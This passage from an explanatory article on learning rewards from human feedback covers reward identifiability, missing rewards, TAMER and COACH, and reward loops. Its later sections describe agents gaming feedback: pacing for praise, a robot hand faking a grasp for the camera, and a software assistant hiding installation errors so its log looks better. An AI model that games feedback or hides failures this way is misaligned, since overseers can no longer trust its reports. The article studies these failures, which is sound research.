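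They describe a person by two parts. One is a reward function R, which stands for what the person wants. The other is a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. Together they produce the person's policy π:

p(R) = π

They then assume the observer knows π perfectly, so it can already predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing more by watching. For the robot's owner, π would be the complete rule for pressing the buttons.

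Theorem 1 shows that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy π whatever the reward function R is. An owner with this planner would press the same buttons whether they loved the vase, hated it or wanted it moved. Combined with Theorem 11, this means that an agent that optimises its best guess at the owner's reward function may do half as badly as the worst possible agent.

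It seems natural to answer that such planners are silly and that the observer should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this does not help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe it. Since anyone can recover the policy from a planner and a reward function just by applying one to the other, no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum, because a few extra lines of code produce them from the policy:

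- The owner wants nothing at all and simply presses according to the rule.
- The owner is perfectly rational, and all they want is to press exactly the buttons they do press.
- The owner hates pressing exactly those buttons and is perfectly *irrational*, so they always do what they hate most.

They argue that a sensible explanation has to be longer because it also has to record which presses reflect the owner's values and which are mistakes. Even if the observer found that explanation, it would be about as simple as one that reverses everything the owner wants and adds a planner that reverses it back.

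This part of the argument is less secure than Theorem 1. Armstrong and Mindermann call the underlying propositions "semi-formal" because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, but there is no agreed definition of one.

If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, the robot needs a *normative assumption*, a claim about people's wants or planning that it could not learn from any amount of observation. One candidate is "People rarely deliberately reward what they hate." Armstrong and Mindermann point out that humans must already share many such assumptions, since they judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it. Designers can therefore build some of these shared assumptions into the robot, which could not have learned them from button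 presses.

Everitt and Hutter claim that very different hypotheses about true utility can fit the same reward signal, even under strong assumptions, and they cite this paper and Theorems 11 and 16 as support. The results support that claim, but they do not show how badly an agent would do with reasonable but imperfect assumptions.

### A slightly wrong model of the person

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study a learner that infers a reward function from a person's demonstrations. The learner has a model of how people with given wants behave, and it picks the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable under that model. Real people behave a little differently from the model, and the paper examines how much error this causes in the inferred reward function.

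Hong and colleagues first show that the inferred reward can be badly wrong however small the permitted gap between model and person. For any such gap, they can construct a person within it for whom the squared error exceeds half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate reward functions. But the construction is adversarial, since it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happened to record. They think anything like this is unlikely in practice.

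Their positive result, Theorem 3, is a bound:

E[squared error in the reward] ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The reward function has numerical parameters, such as how much a broken vase matters, and the left-hand side measures the distance between the true parameters and the inferred ones. The error in the human model is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The bound is proportional to that error, so a more accurate model of human psychology would lead to more accurate rewards.

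The constant c comes from assuming *strong log-concavity*. This means, roughly, that once an action starts to become less likely as a parameter rises, it must not become more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments. They tested simulated biases and one they derived from real human play, using small grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander. In these tests, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

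Armstrong and Mindermann's result still stands, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the true reward function if the human model were right. Their theorem applies to a designer who already has a roughly correct model of people.

The bound also concerns demonstrations, and it does not carry over directly to a remote control. Suppose the reward function has two parameters, how much the owner minds broken vases and how much the owner minds noise. Many combinations of the two give the same chance of a thumbs-up. Take two such combinations and the point halfway between them. Strong log-concavity for both buttons requires thumbs-up and thumbs-down each to be more likely at the halfway point than at either end. This is impossible because the two chances add up to 1. With only two buttons, the assumption can hold only if a single number describes everything the owner wants.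 A similar bound might follow from a weaker condition on the average over many situations. Even that would not help with vases that always break behind the sofa, because the owner's press is the same there however much the owner minds broken vases.

A person can also look irrational because they acted on information missing from the record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each recorded run of behaviour a hidden factor that represents all relevant information the data omit, without trying to reconstruct that information. With the factor set to zero, the method reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If little missing information is needed to explain the behaviour, an analyst can be more confident in using the data. The robot is in much the same position as the analyst, because a thumbs-down that makes no sense given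 its camera images may come from someone who heard the baby wake up.

### Rewards that never arrive

In the examples so far, the owner has pressed a button at every step, even if the press was misleading. But some steps will get no press, because the owner is out, is asleep or has lost the remote control.

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy considers agents whose reward depends on things they don't directly perceive. Someone who donates to a malaria charity is in this position, since she will probably never see the result. Some of these problems can't be solved. In Kosoy's first example, two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the agent will observe but imply that it should take opposite actions. The agent can't learn which is right, even if no mistake is irreversible.

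The agent could replace the hidden reward with its expected value given what it has observed so far. This leaves the expected total reward unchanged, but it hides how much the agent loses by not knowing. Regret compares the agent with a reference agent that knows the true environment, and after the replacement the reference agent has to compute the reward without using that knowledge.

Kosoy's solution restricts what a reward can depend on. An *instrumental state* consists entirely of predictions about what the agent would observe if it took various actions, so two situations that no experiment could distinguish count as the same state. A reward function must assign values to these states continuously, and the value of a probabilistic mixture of states must be the weighted average of their values. Kosoy proves that for every such function, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the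 reward at the moment the experiment began.

The experiment may destroy some of what the agent is trying to make. Kosoy imagines a paperclip-making agent that works levers on the outside of a closed box. It can open a shutter to check for paperclips, but this also makes the machinery inside thrash and ruin them. The agent has to look occasionally to learn what the levers do, but keep the shutter closed most of the time to have any paperclips.

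Whether an owner minds broken vases can qualify as a reward of this kind, because breaking one in plain view would reveal the answer. This excludes any objection that never affected a press, word or purchase. The restriction matters because people care about things they will never find out about, and in Everitt and Hutter's model the true utility of a house does not depend on what anyone perceives.

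*Monitored Markov decision processes*, which Simone Parisi and others introduced in 2024, include the absent supervisor in the model. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), the environment produces a reward at every step, and a linked system called the *monitor*, which might be a human supervisor, determines whether the agent sees it. When the supervisor leaves the room, the agent receives a blank, written ⊥, but the task stays the same and the hidden rewards still count towards the agent's score. The agent can affect the monitor, for example by pressing a button that switches it on. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent has to press such a button to learn the best policy, even though pressing it reduces the agent's reward and the best policy never uses it.

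If the agent can eventually observe every reward, it can learn an optimal policy. If even one reward stays hidden forever, there may be no policy that is best under every possibility the agent cannot rule out. In that case, Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume the worst about any reward it can never see. Their algorithm alternates between episodes in which the agent tries to uncover hidden rewards and episodes in which it acts as well as it can on what it knows. They prove a limit on the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the best cautious policy. The limit grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, and they show this dependence is essentially unavoidable. An owner who reacts to one step in twenty could therefore make learning take about twenty times as long.

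In one test, the agent had to cross a grid to reach a treasure chest, passing squares whose reward of −10 it could never see. Even when the monitor showed other rewards only 5% of the time, the new algorithm learned to avoid those squares. The best earlier algorithm kept returning to them because it never revised its random initial estimate of their value. Across 48 benchmark problems, the new algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on five.

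If the owner is never at home in the evening, a household robot that assumes the worst about rewards it can't see will treat evening cleaning as potentially terrible and may stop doing it. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tried to have the agent generalise from the rewards it does see. Their simulated robot waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for watering the floor. It can ask for monitoring at any step, for a penalty of 0.2, and otherwise sees no reward from the plants.

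They compared three ways of dealing with the blanks:

- A robot that trained a reward model on the visible rewards, and used its predictions throughout, soon stopped asking for monitoring and watered the plants well.
- A robot that discarded every step without a visible reward learned to ask for monitoring whenever it watered.
- A robot that counted each blank as 0 asked for monitoring all the time.

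Counting moments without a button press as 0 would be even worse if 0 meant thumbs-down on the remote control, because the robot would conclude that its owner was displeased when nobody was home.

Generalisation let the agents do nearly as well as possible in some environments where the problem is unsolvable under the formal definition. It also led to mistakes where they could not see the reward, much as a robot that learned to water ferns might overwater a cactus. To reduce these mistakes, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train a collection of reward models, draw N of them at a time, and improve the policy against the k models that give it the lowest scores. A smaller k makes the agent more cautious.

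All this work on monitored processes depends on a *truthful* monitor, which may hide a reward but never gives a false one. An owner who presses thumbs-up without having seen the broken vase violates this condition. A third button for "I didn't see" would turn some of the false rewards into missing ones, which the agent can handle. The button would not help when owners do not know they missed anything.

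Blanks can also mislead the robot when the owner's opinion of a step affects whether they press a button. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) addresses rewards that are "missing not at random", meaning that whether a reward is missing depends on its value. Suppose the owner is content with 80 steps out of 100 and annoyed by the other 20, but presses a button after only 10% of the steps they like and 90% of those they dislike. The robot receives 8 thumbs-up and 18 thumbs-down. If it ignores the blanks, it will conclude that the owner approves of about 31% of its work. It could recover the correct figure of 80% if it knew the two rates at which the owner presses, but these rates are part of the human's reward policy, which it does not know.

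## How people press the buttons and how algorithms read the presses

Since the early 2000s, researchers have had people train programs with rewards and punishments to study how they use reward buttons, and have built learning algorithms around the findings. Each algorithm assumes something about what a press means. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, some assumption is necessary, because watching the owner could never be enough to establish what the presses mean.

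### How people train

Charles Isbell and colleagues (2001) put a program called Cobot into a text-based online community, where it learned how to interact from many users' feedback. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) lists Cobot among the cases where treating human feedback as a reward to maximise had some success. But Cobot's users gave less feedback over time. They may have grown tired or stopped praising behaviour they had come to expect. In the second case, a press depends on what the program used to do as well as on what it has just done.

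Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had 18 people train a simulated agent in a virtual kitchen. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, report that 69.8% of the rewards in that study were positive. Even in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was generally at its worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive rewards than negative ones. Thomaz and Breazeal also found evidence that people gave both feedback on what the agent had just done and guidance about what it should do next. An algorithm that treats every press as feedback will therefore credit some presses to the wrong action.

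Knox and Stone found the same generosity in two of their earlier experiments, in which 27 people taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 taught a simulated car to climb a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

If people press one button 70% of the time and the other 30%, a press still carries about 0.88 bits of information, out of a maximum of 1. This bias therefore does little harm to an algorithm that treats presses as evidence, but it can cause an algorithm that adds them up to fail.

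Trainers also often press neither button. Robert Loftin and colleagues (2015) built an algorithm called SABL, which treats feedback as evidence of the behaviour the trainer wants and estimates how often the trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. That estimate determines how the algorithm interprets silence. Suppose a trainer praises 90% of correct actions, punishes 30% of wrong ones and otherwise does nothing. Silence then follows 10% of correct actions and 70% of wrong ones, so an action that was equally likely to be correct or wrong before the silence is 87.5% likely to be wrong after it. If the trainer instead praises 30% of correct actions and punishes 90% of wrong ones, the same action is 87.5% likely to be correct.

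Mark Ho and colleagues (2015) found that people often rate an action by how it compares with the best one available, rather than by its immediate result, according to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025). When a robot turns towards a dusty corner, an owner who rates actions this way will press thumbs-up because turning was the right thing to do, even though the robot has not cleaned anything yet. In the title of a 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues say that people use rewards and punishments "as communication, not reinforcements".

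### TAMER: predicting the press

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2009. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The algorithm learns to predict how the trainer will rate each action in each state, and the agent then takes the action with the highest predicted rating:

a = argmax_a R̂_H(s, a)

R̂_H(s, a) is the predicted human reward for action a in state s, and "argmax" picks the action with the largest predicted reward. Predicting a rating is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. The labels need care because the agent has moved on to another action by the time the trainer reacts.

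People typically press a button 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are reacting to, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. TAMER therefore divides the credit for each press among recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each one. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this idea to research on how long people take to respond in visual search tasks. If a robot makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, and every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, TAMER splits the credit for one press among about 18 decisions.

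*Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (2019) gives the error that TAMER tries to minimise as

u(t) · [R_t − R̂(S_t, A_t)]²

Here R_t is the trainer's feedback, and u(t) is the weight that accounts for the delay. Presses in quick succession add up, so a trainer with only two buttons can still give strong or weak praise.

TAMER ignores future rewards, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This would fail if the reward arrived only when the floor was clean, but it can work with human feedback because the trainer has already looked ahead. A trainer who praises the robot for turning towards a dusty corner is in effect telling it that the corner is worth visiting.

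The drawback is that the trainer has to direct every part of the behaviour. As Knox and Stone note, an agent that uses a reward model in this way can learn from it what to do but not why. If someone moves a chair into the robot's usual path, the robot won't know where the path was supposed to lead.

Shane Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise (2013), treats each press as a label for whether an action was right, not as a reward, and allows for mistakes. Suppose the robot has to choose between two actions that it considers equally likely to be right, and its owner labels actions correctly 80% of the time. After three thumbs-up and one thumbs-down for one of the actions, the odds that it is the right one are (0.8/0.2)², or 16 to 1. More presses make the robot more certain, but they don't add to a reward total that it tries to increase.

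### COACH: praise for improvement

TAMER, SABL and Advise all assume that the trainer's opinion of an action does not depend on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by having people on Amazon Mechanical Turk train a virtual dog to cross a grid quickly without stepping on certain squares. After each step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

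The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two runs, some participants saw a bad dog that walked through the forbidden squares, some saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third run, every dog took the detour. The ratings of its first step, which was identical for everyone, were:

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
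|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, and the others tended to punish it. Fatigue can't explain this, because everyone had watched the same number of runs. The paper does not state the number of participants, and the positive result for the formerly bad dog was only just significant. Still, the group that had watched the bad dog differed clearly from each of the others (p < 0.01).

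MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people reward improvement, and they model feedback with the *advantage function*:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy π. V^π(s) is the expected return if it follows π from state s onward. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than what the agent would normally do.

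Suppose the robot can ignore a spill, wipe it with a dry cloth or mop it, with expected returns of 1, 2 and 3. Wiping has an advantage of about +1 if the robot nearly always ignores spills, but about −1 once it nearly always mops. Mopping's advantage starts at about 2 and shrinks towards 0 as mopping becomes the normal behaviour, which would also explain why Cobot's users stopped pressing.

The advantage function does not fit the dog data perfectly. If ratings followed it, a dog that repeated its usual behaviour would get a rating near 0, and one that got worse would get the lowest rating. Instead, the dog that repeated its detour had the lowest average, although the difference between it and the dog that got worse was not significant. The participants may have compared the dog's behaviour partly with its past behaviour and partly with the best route, which the instructions had told them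 to teach.

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this model is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an ordinary *actor-critic* algorithm, one component chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. In COACH, the trainer takes the place of the critic. After feedback f, the parameters θ that determine the agent's policy change by

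Δθ = α · ∇_θ π(s, a) · f / π(s, a)

The learning rate α sets the size of the change. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇_θ π(s, a) makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a), the action's current probability, keeps common actions from gaining an advantage just because they get more presses. Positive feedback raises the action's probability, and negative feedback lowers it. If the robot mops with a probability of 20% and otherwise ignores the spill, one press of +1 at a learning rate of 0.05 raises the probability of mopping to about 21.3% in a standard version of the policy.

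If the average feedback equals the advantage, these updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve. The trainer would have to know the agent's policy to give such feedback exactly. In practice, people estimate the policy from what they have watched the agent do.

COACH changes nothing when it receives no feedback, and this avoids a strange failure of TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TAMER robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many quick rewards, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying below its estimate for driving. In COACH, any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely.

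They also compared the two algorithms with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises discounted return, in a simulation where the agent had to cross a grid while avoiding some squares. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for results only | Learned well | Could fail | Poor at first setting, reasonable when feedback also reached earlier actions |
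| Praise for each correct step | Did badly, went in loops | Slightly better than COACH | Did well |
| Advantage over current policy | Mostly did badly; 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. The last row also uses the exact advantage, which no human trainer could supply.

On a physical robot, COACH learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, and TAMER learned three of them. To allow for reaction time, COACH applied each press to the robot's actions about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to all the actions before that. The weight halved about every half second for ordinary presses, but only about every four minutes for a special +4 reward, so one press could reinforce a whole sequence of actions. The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and knew how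 to give the kind of feedback COACH was designed for, so someone without that knowledge might have had less success.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH, despite the word "convergent" in its name, can behave suboptimally whether the feedback is about the correct policy, reward or advantage. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges with all three kinds of feedback.

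### Neural networks and live ratings

The original TAMER and COACH robots needed hand-made image features, such as how much pink the camera saw in each part of the picture. In Deep TAMER, Garrett Warnell and colleagues used a neural network to learn from pixels in short training sessions, and stored past feedback so the network could reuse it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) did the same for COACH and compared the result with Deep TAMER in the video game Minecraft.

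More recent systems also need a way to keep training after the person leaves. In GUIDE, people rate the agent continuously on a scale, and the agent uses these ratings directly as rewards. Another program learns to predict the ratings so that it can replace the person later. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) keeps this arrangement but addresses the drift in people's standards. Suppose an owner rates a robot's mediocre vacuuming 0.8 in the morning and, with higher expectations, rates better vacuuming 0.5 in the afternoon. A program trained on these numbers would learn that the morning's work was better. Pref-GUIDE instead turns ratings from the same short period, when the owner's standards have little time to change, into comparisons such as "this moment was better than the one just before". These comparisons do not directly show whether the afternoon's work was better than the morning's.

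Researchers still don't agree on how best to read the presses. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the central theoretical lesson of this research is that human feedback is not a reward in the usual mathematical sense. Yet GUIDE treats it as one, and according to *Pref-GUIDE* this can work better in difficult visual tasks. The choice may matter less in tasks where an agent can't easily collect praise without making progress.

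### Walking back and forth for praise

Suppose a robot is five steps from its charging station, and its training run ends when it gets there. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the station and −0.5 for each step away. A robot that walks straight to the station earns 5. A robot that repeatedly takes one step forward and one step back earns 0.5 per round trip, so it has 5.5 after eleven round trips. It can continue indefinitely, so a robot that maximises the undiscounted sum of rewards has no reason to arrive.

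Discounting helps only if it is steep. When the robot is one step from the station, it can arrive and earn 1, or it can keep stepping back and forth and earn

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

This exceeds 1 whenever γ is above about 0.82. The robot then walks to within one step of the station and paces there until someone intervenes. With rewards of 1 and 0, as in Everitt and Hutter's set-up, a thumbs-down subtracts nothing and the threshold falls to about 0.62.

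Knox and Stone called this the "positive circuits" problem in an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Their 2014 paper tested how often real trainers cause it. They took the reward models that TAMER had learned from the 19 trainers of the hill-climbing car and trained new agents to maximise those rewards with different discount factors. All 19 models produced the worst possible performance with a factor of 1, and 18 did with 0.99. For every model, the agent trained with a factor of 1 never reached the top of the hill, yet it collected more predicted reward per attempt than the agent trained with a factor of 0. The five agents that Knox and Stone watched were all going in circuits.

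Those trainers had taught agents that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have trained a more far-sighted agent differently. In a new experiment, Knox and Stone had people on Mechanical Turk teach a simulated robot to find water in a grid, where the shortest route took 19 steps. They randomly assigned trainers to robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 and, after removing unusable data, had 42 trainers left. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 trainers, 35 gave rewards that created at least one circuit an agent could repeat forever for a net gain in reward.

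With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers adapted by giving more punishment than reward, and one person who trained a robot at 0.9 remarked that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." But half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still left at least one circuit that earned a positive total. To avoid this, a trainer has to make sure that no route back to the same place does so, which Knox and Stone think may be very unnatural. Making the reward at the goal large enough is no easier. In the charging-station example with a discount factor of 0.99, arrival would have to earn about 25 to beat pacing.

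A discount factor of 0 solves the problem, since a robot that considers only the next press will always choose +1 over −0.5. Knox and Stone also found a solution that lets the robot look ahead: they changed the task so that a robot that reached the goal returned to the start and kept earning rewards. In the charging-station example, a robot that keeps walking to the station then earns 1 per step, while a robot that paces earns an average of 0.25.

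In this version, the 84 trainers whose robots had discount factors below 1 achieved similar results whatever the factor, but the robots with higher factors had learned more about the task. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route of the robots that had learned to reach the goal reliably, 9 of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, while none with a factor below 0.9 did.

These robots could reconsider the value of every square many times between steps because the grid had only 30 squares. In a larger world, an agent has to concentrate on places near its current position. When Knox and Stone imposed this limit, the median number of steps before the robot first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that generous praise was again the cause, and that the robot stayed where it was because it had learned to expect praise in the squares it knew and expected nothing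 from squares it had never considered.

### Means treated as ends

A trainer who praises a step towards the charging station rewards something that is valuable only because of what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues show how little of this it takes to go badly wrong. They write the reward that the agent learns, up to scale and a constant, as a mixture:

(1 − β) · r + β · V*

Here r is what the person actually wants in each state, V* is how promising the state's future is under the best policy, and β is how much the learned reward mixes the two.

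Their example has three states, which might describe a robot that mops up spills. Each step spent waiting for a spill gives a reward of 0. Each step spent standing in the kitchen with the mop ready gives −1, because the robot is in the way. Mopping the floor gives 100, and then the robot has to wait again. Spills are rare, so when the robot tries to leave the waiting state, it succeeds on only 1% of steps. The best policy is to fetch the mop and use it whenever possible, which gives an average true reward of about 0.97 per step.

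Now suppose the robot learns that having the mop ready is worth 5, because its owner was pleased to see it. The robot would earn an average learned reward of about 1.03 per step by mopping, but it earns 5 per step by standing in the kitchen with the mop, so it stands there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, a mixture with slightly more than 2% of V* is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, has the same effect if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

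They also show how a standard method of learning rewards could cause this confusion. The method has people choose between short clips of behaviour and assumes that they choose the clip with the greater total reward. But people may also consider how promising the situation is at the end of each clip. If they choose in this way between single steps from the same starting point, the method learns V* plus a constant as the reward, which completely confuses means with ends.

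The proofs concern a three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of confusion to be too restrictive for real cases. But a similar failure had already occurred in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with a reward function learned from people, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. At every step there, it could collect the learned reward for being near the key, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

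A reward that compares each action with the best available one is safer in principle. The best action gets 0 and every other action gets less, so no circuit can have a positive total reward. Knox and others (2024) showed that the best policies stay the best under such a reward. But an agent that learned only an approximation of this reward did poorly in several tasks that end at a goal. If an error gives each step of some circuit a reward of +0.01, an agent that does not discount future rewards will again prefer the circuit to finishing.

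### Presses that deserve no credit

TAMER and COACH avoid these loops because they do not maximise a long-run total of human rewards. This also removes one incentive for tampering. A robot with a discount factor of 0 will not take even one unrewarded step towards seizing the remote control, however much reward that would bring later.

In the dog experiment, the same detour received an average rating of about 10 after bad behaviour and −11 after good behaviour. An agent that added up its ratings over a long period might therefore gain by behaving badly first and then improving. COACH removes this incentive because it uses the better rating only to make the detour more likely.

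But both algorithms treat each press as the trainer's opinion of what the agent did. Suppose the cleaning robot accidentally bumps into the remote control and sends itself a thumbs-up. TAMER will raise its prediction for the actions of the previous second, and COACH will make them more likely. The robot may then bump into the remote again without ever planning to. The same problem arises if the vase breaks behind the sofa and the owner, seeing only a robot hard at work, presses thumbs-up. TAMER learns to predict praise for the work that broke the vase, and COACH learns to repeat it. A better account of what people mean by a press can't correct a press that the owner never made, or one that the owner would have taken back after looking behind the sofa.

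## Judging from what the person can see

A person with two buttons can reward only what seems to have happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with the AI company DeepMind, that trains an agent on a reward function learned from an evaluator's choices between pairs of short video clips. About 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour, taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. But a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that on video it appeared to be holding the object.

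The robot could learn to do this without planning to deceive anyone, because agents trained this way start by acting at random. If the hand happened to stop in front of the object and this looked like a grasp, the evaluator would choose that clip, and training would make the movement more common. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. This didn't require changing the algorithm, but someone first had to notice that the grasp was fake.

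### Poor views and altered views

The owner on the sofa sees only half the carpet, whatever the robot does. This poor view can mislead the owner even if the robot doesn't tamper with it. If the robot holds up a photograph of a clean carpet, it alters the view. Everitt and Hutter's equations represent the poor view with the owner's observation function and the alteration with a corruption function.

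The faked grasp is closer to a poor view. The robot moved its hand to a place where the camera could not show whether the hand was holding the object. The robot did nothing to the camera or the video.

A poor view does harm even if the robot never exploits it. If nobody can see the dust under the sofa, cleaning there earns no more praise than idling, so the robot has no reason to do it. A robot can also exploit a poor view without altering it, by creating situations that look better than they are. The difference between a poor view and an altered one matters mainly for choosing a fix, because a second camera can correct a poor view, but a robot that can alter what one camera shows may be able to alter what both show.

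### Feedback on beliefs

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of feedback from a person with a poor view. The person sees part of what happened, such as a log file, and forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each sequence of events that might lie behind it. The person then judges the run by its *apparent return*, the average of the true returns of those sequences, weighted by the person's belief:

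G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Here s is the sequence that really happened, O(s) is what the person sees of it, and G is the true return. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the person assigns to the sequence s′ after seeing O(s), and the sum runs over all s′. In the model, what the person sees depends only on the state of the environment, which excludes an agent that alters the view directly, for example by reporting false results.

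As in the robot-hand experiment, the person compares two runs. The probability of preferring the first is

σ(β · [G_obs(first) − G_obs(second)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. β measures how reliably the person picks the run that looks better. Standard training from human comparisons assumes that the person saw everything. With enough comparisons, it learns the apparent return and trains the agent to maximise that instead of the true return.

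A person can err in two directions. The *overestimation error* of a run is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse than it is. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and also a higher average apparent return.
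- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower average true return. It corrects the person's pessimism at too high a price.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor going over last week's work. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the student and supervisor have no time left to plan what to do next.

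Theorem 4.5 covers cases where chance plays no part in what the person sees of a given state. It compares a policy that is best by appearance, but not in truth, with one that is best in truth but not by appearance. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For every policy,

average apparent return − average true return = average overestimation − average underestimation

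The policy that looks best appears better than the truly best policy but does less good, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

The theorem describes what form failures take, but not how often they occur. An agent trained on how its behavior looks to the person may still learn the truly best policy. "Deceptive" implies no intention here, because it is defined only in terms of errors and returns.

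### The hidden error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, a software assistant installs the drivers for a graphics card and then has to decide whether to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for computation. The installation may fail. The assistant can add code to its command that discards any error message, and the person sees only the log.

| What happens after the drivers are installed | What the log shows | True return |
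|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops | Drivers installed | 1 |
| CUDA installs successfully | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the error is visible | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the error is hidden | Drivers installed | −5 |

*The returns in the example, with a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure.*

When the log shows only the drivers, the person cannot tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. In one simulated case, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the person considers these two explanations equally likely. The person therefore values such a log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, but a visible failure at −4. An assistant that shows its errors has a true and apparent average return of 3.5. One that hides them has a true average of 3 but an apparent average of 4.5, so training selects this behavior, which is called deceptive inflation.

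The person in this case was already quite suspicious. With these returns, the agent gains from hiding failures unless the person thinks there is more than a five-in-six chance that a log reporting no failure conceals one.

More suspicion causes a different problem, called overjustification. In another simulated case, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. But the person thinks there is a 90% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, which makes stopping look worth −4.4. A visible attempt to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, so training selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because stopping would look like hiding a failure.

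Giving feedback more cleverly doesn't always let the person avoid both failures. Lang and colleagues give a small example in which no pattern of preferences works, retold here with a robot and some dust. The robot can leave the dust where it is, sweep it under the rug or vacuum it up. Vacuuming is best, but it occasionally fails and leaves the dust in view. Sweeping the dust under the rug does the owner no good, but the result looks exactly like a clean floor. If the owner prefers a floor that looks clean, the robot learns to sweep the dust under the rug, because that never fails to hide it. If the owner prefers visible dust, the robot learns to leave it. To teach the robot to vacuum, the owner would have to see under the rug, or the training method would have to account for what the owner can't see.

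### A single button with a threshold

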